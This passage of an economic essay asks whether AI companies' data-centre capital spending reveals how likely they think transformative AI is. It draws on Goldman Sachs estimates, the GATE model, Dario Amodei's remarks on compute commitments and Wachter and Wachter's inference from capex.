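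He had in mind plans for 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centres. If each gigawatt needs as much revenue as Goldman Sachs calculates, and AI companies spend half their sales on computing, 100 gigawatts would need about $2.3 trillion a year from end customers and 250 gigawatts would need $5.8 trillion. Briggs estimates that the ordinary gain from AI will be about $7.3 trillion a year worldwide by 2034. If he is right, AI companies could pay for the smaller build-out with about a third of that gain, so it doesn't require AGI. The larger one would take almost 80%, and it is hard to imagine AI companies capturing that much in a competitive market.

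In his July 2026 update, which was more hopeful about sales, Cahn didn't mention AGI.

Briggs leaves superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, out of his baseline. In 2024 he called such outcomes "possible but premature", because forecasts of them assumed AI well beyond the models of the time. In the same report, Acemoglu said he didn't find superintelligence likely even within 30 years. Briggs and his colleague Devesh Kodnani called the more extreme predictions "very premature" in a separate Goldman Sachs article. In a 2026 interview with Goldman Sachs, Briggs's baseline was still a 15% rise in productivity once companies have fully adopted AI.

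None of this shows what the companies' executives believe, but some have stated their beliefs directly. Wachter and Wachter report that SpaceX's Elon Musk predicted in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years. Such a statement is clearer evidence of belief than a calculation from capital spending, although Musk also has shares and computing to sell, which gives him a reason to sound optimistic.

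### What a purchase reveals about the buyer

Required revenue is the least a company must expect to justify its spending, and it may expect more. In the $100 billion example, a company that expects $57 billion a year from end customers will build the data centre, and so will one that expects $200 billion. If chips are scarce, the more optimistic company may be unable to buy more than the other. The formula therefore gives only the lowest p that would justify the spending for a given R0 and RT.

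Companies also decide how much to spend based on the expected return on additional spending, while the published figures are averages over all spending. Suppose a cloud provider spends $200 billion and needs about $57 billion a year in revenue to earn a 10% return. The first $150 billion of equipment brings in $60 billion a year from ordinary customers. The last $50 billion brings in $142 billion a year if AI is transformative and nothing otherwise.

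On average the provider earns enough from ordinary AI, so the formula gives a p of zero. But the last $50 billion has to bring in $14.2 billion a year, and spending it is worthwhile only if the provider puts the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more. To detect that belief, an outsider would need to know what the last data centre is likely to earn, which companies don't publish. The provider might also have spent the money because it wanted to keep up with a rival, liked risk or could get finance easily.

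Chip purchases are evidence only of what a company expects over the next five years or so. A company that is certain transformative AI will arrive in 2035 has little reason to buy extra chips in 2026, since they will probably be obsolete by then. Low spending today would therefore be weak evidence that executives doubt AI will ever be transformative.

Buildings last longer than the equipment inside them, but companies can use them for other things. In the $100 billion example, the $35 billion of buildings costs about $4 billion a year over 20 years at a 10% return, compared with $17 billion a year for the $65 billion of equipment. A company that is unsure about AI can put up the building, wait to buy the chips, and fill it with ordinary cloud servers if AI demand is lower than hoped. A small chance of very high AI demand can be enough to justify putting up the building.

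Companies can also cut later spending. In a podcast with Goldman Sachs, Covello described a scenario in which the hyperscalers slow their capex slightly to recover some of their free cash flow. This ability to cut is the main problem with inferring a 55% probability from Bain's $6 trillion revenue requirement, which is based on $1.5 trillion of capex in 2031. Companies don't have to commit most of that money for years, and by then they will know much more about what customers pay. They can spend less if sales are weak, and strong sales may support the spending without transformative AI, so nobody has to believe the 55% figure in 2026.

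### Expected growth and interest rates

An expectation of transformative AI could also raise R by raising interest rates. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that rates should rise whether people expect AI to go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who think AI may kill everyone also have less reason to save, so in both cases borrowers have to offer savers higher rates.

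In the original online version of the argument, Chow and colleagues noted that inflation-adjusted interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly underestimating it.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the kind of economic growth could matter a great deal. People may save less if they expect to have more of the same goods, but if they expect a costly treatment that adds 20 healthy years to their lives, they may save more to afford it.

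Bond yields have also moved in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues would expect, which is that good news about AI raises yields. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about AI progress, judging by a crowdsourced forecast. Andrews and Farboodi still think this suggests that investors may take transformative AI seriously.

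Wachter and Wachter offer one possible explanation. Faster growth would shrink the US government's debt relative to the economy and make default less likely, so lenders would accept a slightly lower rate. They estimate that this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of a rise in interest rates. Uncertainty about AI could also lead people to save more as a precaution.

Data centre investors could still require a higher return, because they bear the risk that the boom doesn't arrive. Wachter and Wachter find that the safe interest rate rises by about half a percentage point and the extra return on shares by about three points, assuming moderate risk aversion and the extreme case where AI makes up nearly the whole economy. If these increases raised the required return in the $100 billion example from 10% to 13.7%, end customers would have to pay $62 billion a year instead of $57 billion.

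That is an increase of about 9%. An analyst who compares R with RT should apply this increase, but it changes p much less than the choice of R0 does. Long-term interest rates also reflect what bond investors believe, and those investors may disagree with the executives who order the chips.

### Whether believers would spend far more

The opposite inference is that the hyperscalers do not expect transformative AI, because they would spend many times more if they did. The best support for this inference comes from GATE, a model of the world economy that Epoch AI published in March 2025.

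GATE first converts spending on chips and research into computing power, with an allowance for better algorithms. It then converts that computing power into the share of work that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do it. These workers, people and other capital produce the world's output, and part of that output pays for more AI. GATE finds the path of spending that gives households the most valuable consumption over time.

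Potlogea and Ho report that the best level of AI investment for 2025 in this model was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is about 50 times what the five largest American spenders invested that year. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* puts their total at almost half a trillion dollars, including spending on things other than AI.

Some of the gap comes from GATE's default assumption that the world knows in advance how AI will develop. Potlogea and Ho also ran a version in which AI developers miss much of the benefit of their research, and there is a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks. The first change alone barely affected the first year's investment, but with both changes it fell to about 15% of world output. That would be $18 trillion in today's economy, about 16 times what Goldman Sachs expects the world to invest in AI in 2026.

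GATE has a single planner who counts every benefit to households, while a company counts only what customers pay it. If AI did work worth $50 trillion and sellers kept a tenth of the value, the planner would count $50 trillion and the sellers $5 trillion. Comparing the companies' spending with GATE's results therefore doesn't show that they put the probability of full automation far below 50%. The model's technical paper, *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that it leaves out competition between companies and doesn't calculate prices, wages or interest rates. Nobody can therefore check the model against GPU rental prices or the return that investors demand.

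GATE also can't show what a sceptic would spend in a world where the sceptic is right, because the AI in the model always becomes able to do all work eventually, even when the planner doubts it will. In the version with uncertainty, the optimistic and pessimistic forecasts agree until AI models are large enough to test them, so building larger models is partly a way to find out which forecast is right.

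The model's other predictions are a reason for caution. Under its default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI warned readers in its announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), not to treat the outputs as precise predictions. Potlogea and Ho list several other reasons why real spending might be lower, including regulation, taxes on unusually high profits, the cost of robots and people's reluctance to believe in sudden change. They can't tell which matters most, but they still think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

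In the GATE model, most of the spending comes before AI produces much value, because investing earlier makes automation arrive sooner. Low AI revenue during a build-out is therefore compatible with confidence in transformative AI, but also with an ordinary delay or a mistake.

### Why Anthropic doesn't buy more computing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects transformative AI soon but has explained why the company doesn't spend as though that were certain. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why Anthropic wasn't buying as much computing as it could get. Amodei had a hunch, which he put at about 50/50, that a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away.

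Amodei replied that he was much less sure when the revenue would follow. It might take one or two years after the technology arrived, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long. New drugs, for example, still need trials, factories and approval. But a company has to reserve computing a year or two before using it.

He used Anthropic's growth to illustrate the problem. Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that pace, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To match that forecast, Anthropic would have to commit to $1 trillion of computing a year for five years. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, or the growth came a year late, the company would go bankrupt.

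The possibility of bankruptcy makes a company's spending an unreliable guide to p. Suppose a company can commit to $1 trillion of computing a year and has no other costs. It expects $2 trillion of revenue if AI is transformative and $200 billion if it isn't. The formula gives a break-even probability of 44%, so a company that puts the chance at 50% would make money on average. But it would also have a 50% chance of owing $1 trillion with only $200 billion coming in. A sensible company might refuse to make the commitment, and an analyst who applied the formula to its purchases would wrongly conclude that it put the chance of transformative AI below 44%.

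Anthropic's later accounts fit this explanation. If its annualised revenue keeps rising by about $10 billion a month, as it did in October, it will reach about $100 billion by the end of 2026, as the tenfold forecast predicted. But its purchase commitments from late 2027 to the end of 2030 would require sales of only about $234 billion a year, less than a quarter of the $1 trillion the forecast gives for the end of 2027.

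Amodei gave two further reasons. The world can't produce $10 trillion of computing by mid-2027. Extra computing for training also brings diminishing returns, so going from $50 billion a year to $70 billion might add little. Patel answered that the increase could matter a lot if a competitor was buying more. He also suggested that Anthropic's purchases were consistent with believing AI was ten years away from producing trillions of dollars of value. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to see how revenue wouldn't reach trillions before 2030.

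For the industry as a whole, Amodei expects spending to reach the level Patel had in mind. He estimated that companies would add 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and roughly triple that each year, to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At Goldman's $42 billion per gigawatt, the 30–40 gigawatts he expects for 2027 would cost $1.3–1.7 trillion, close to the bank's forecast of $1.8 trillion for that year. But 300 gigawatts would cost $12.6 trillion, or about 10% of world output, and Wall Street analysts expect hyperscalers to spend only $1.1–1.2 trillion on capex in 2029. Spending up to 2027 is therefore weak evidence of whether companies share Amodei's view, though spending in 2028 and 2029 could be much stronger evidence.

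Anthropic rents most of its computing, so suppliers such as Amazon do the capital spending. A supplier with a signed contract needs to believe that Anthropic will pay, but it doesn't need to expect transformative AI.

### An attempt to infer beliefs from capex

In his 2025 essay, Cahn imagined a "market-implied AGI probability" that would rise with data centre capex, but he didn't calculate it. Wachter and Wachter made a more complete attempt to infer beliefs from spending.

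In the model, companies buy equipment until the next dollar of it just earns the required return. The best amount of equipment is then proportional to the AI sector's productivity, so if companies want 2.7 times as much equipment, they must believe productivity has risen 2.7-fold. This holds whatever the required return is, as long as it hasn't changed.

Wachter and Wachter start with the $155 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent in 2022. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and this spending only replaced what wore out, the companies had $620 billion of equipment. Their actual and expected capex for 2024–2027 totals $2.45 trillion. Some of that money expands the stock of equipment at the start, and the rest replaces a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. A stock of about $1.67 trillion, or 2.7 times the original, fits that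 total.

Because the AI sector was only about 3% of the economy, a 2.7-fold rise in its productivity adds about 5% to US GDP by 2030. That is far more than Acemoglu's 0.9%, but slightly less than the 6.1% that Briggs expected by 2034 without superintelligence. On this reading, the companies must expect a large gain to justify their spending up to 2027, but not a transformative one.

The 5% gain in GDP is less sensitive to the starting point than the 2.7-fold rise in productivity is. Suppose half of the 2022 capex had nothing to do with AI and the companies have kept spending that amount on other things. The AI sector then starts at half the size and its productivity has to rise 4.4-fold, but the gain in GDP is still about 5%.

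Wachter and Wachter also describe much larger outcomes. If one more jump of the same size occurs by 2030, AI adds about 20% to GDP, and if two occur, it adds 58%. They give these outcomes probabilities of 50% and 25%, based on an assumed 50% chance of a jump in each of two years. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, and did not infer it from capex.

They also assume that nobody expected further jumps when planning the 2024–2027 spending. If companies did expect them, a smaller first jump could explain the same spending. In the same model, companies would want the same amount of equipment after a 1.9-fold rise in productivity if there were also a 50% chance each year of another rise that size. Capex alone therefore doesn't show whether companies think AI has already become very productive or expect that it soon will.

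Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the companies could be wrong, as telecoms companies were about fibre. Wachter and Wachter also overestimate electricity use, because they treat Amodei's $10–15 billion per gigawatt as the full price when he was describing a yearly cost. At $42 billion per gigawatt, the $1.76 trillion of equipment in their most cautious long-run case would correspond to about 42 gigawatts, not 141.

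The only probability derived from market data comes from share prices. In May 2026, S&P 500 dividends were about 1% of share prices. If investors want a return of 8% a year after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A 4% chance each year of a jump that multiplies AI productivity by 2.7 would produce that average growth in the AI sector.

This calculation assumes that all the expected dividend growth across the index comes from AI. If dividends would have grown by 2% a year without AI, the chance falls to about 3% a year. The calculation also reflects the beliefs of shareholders, who may be more or less optimistic than the companies doing the spending.
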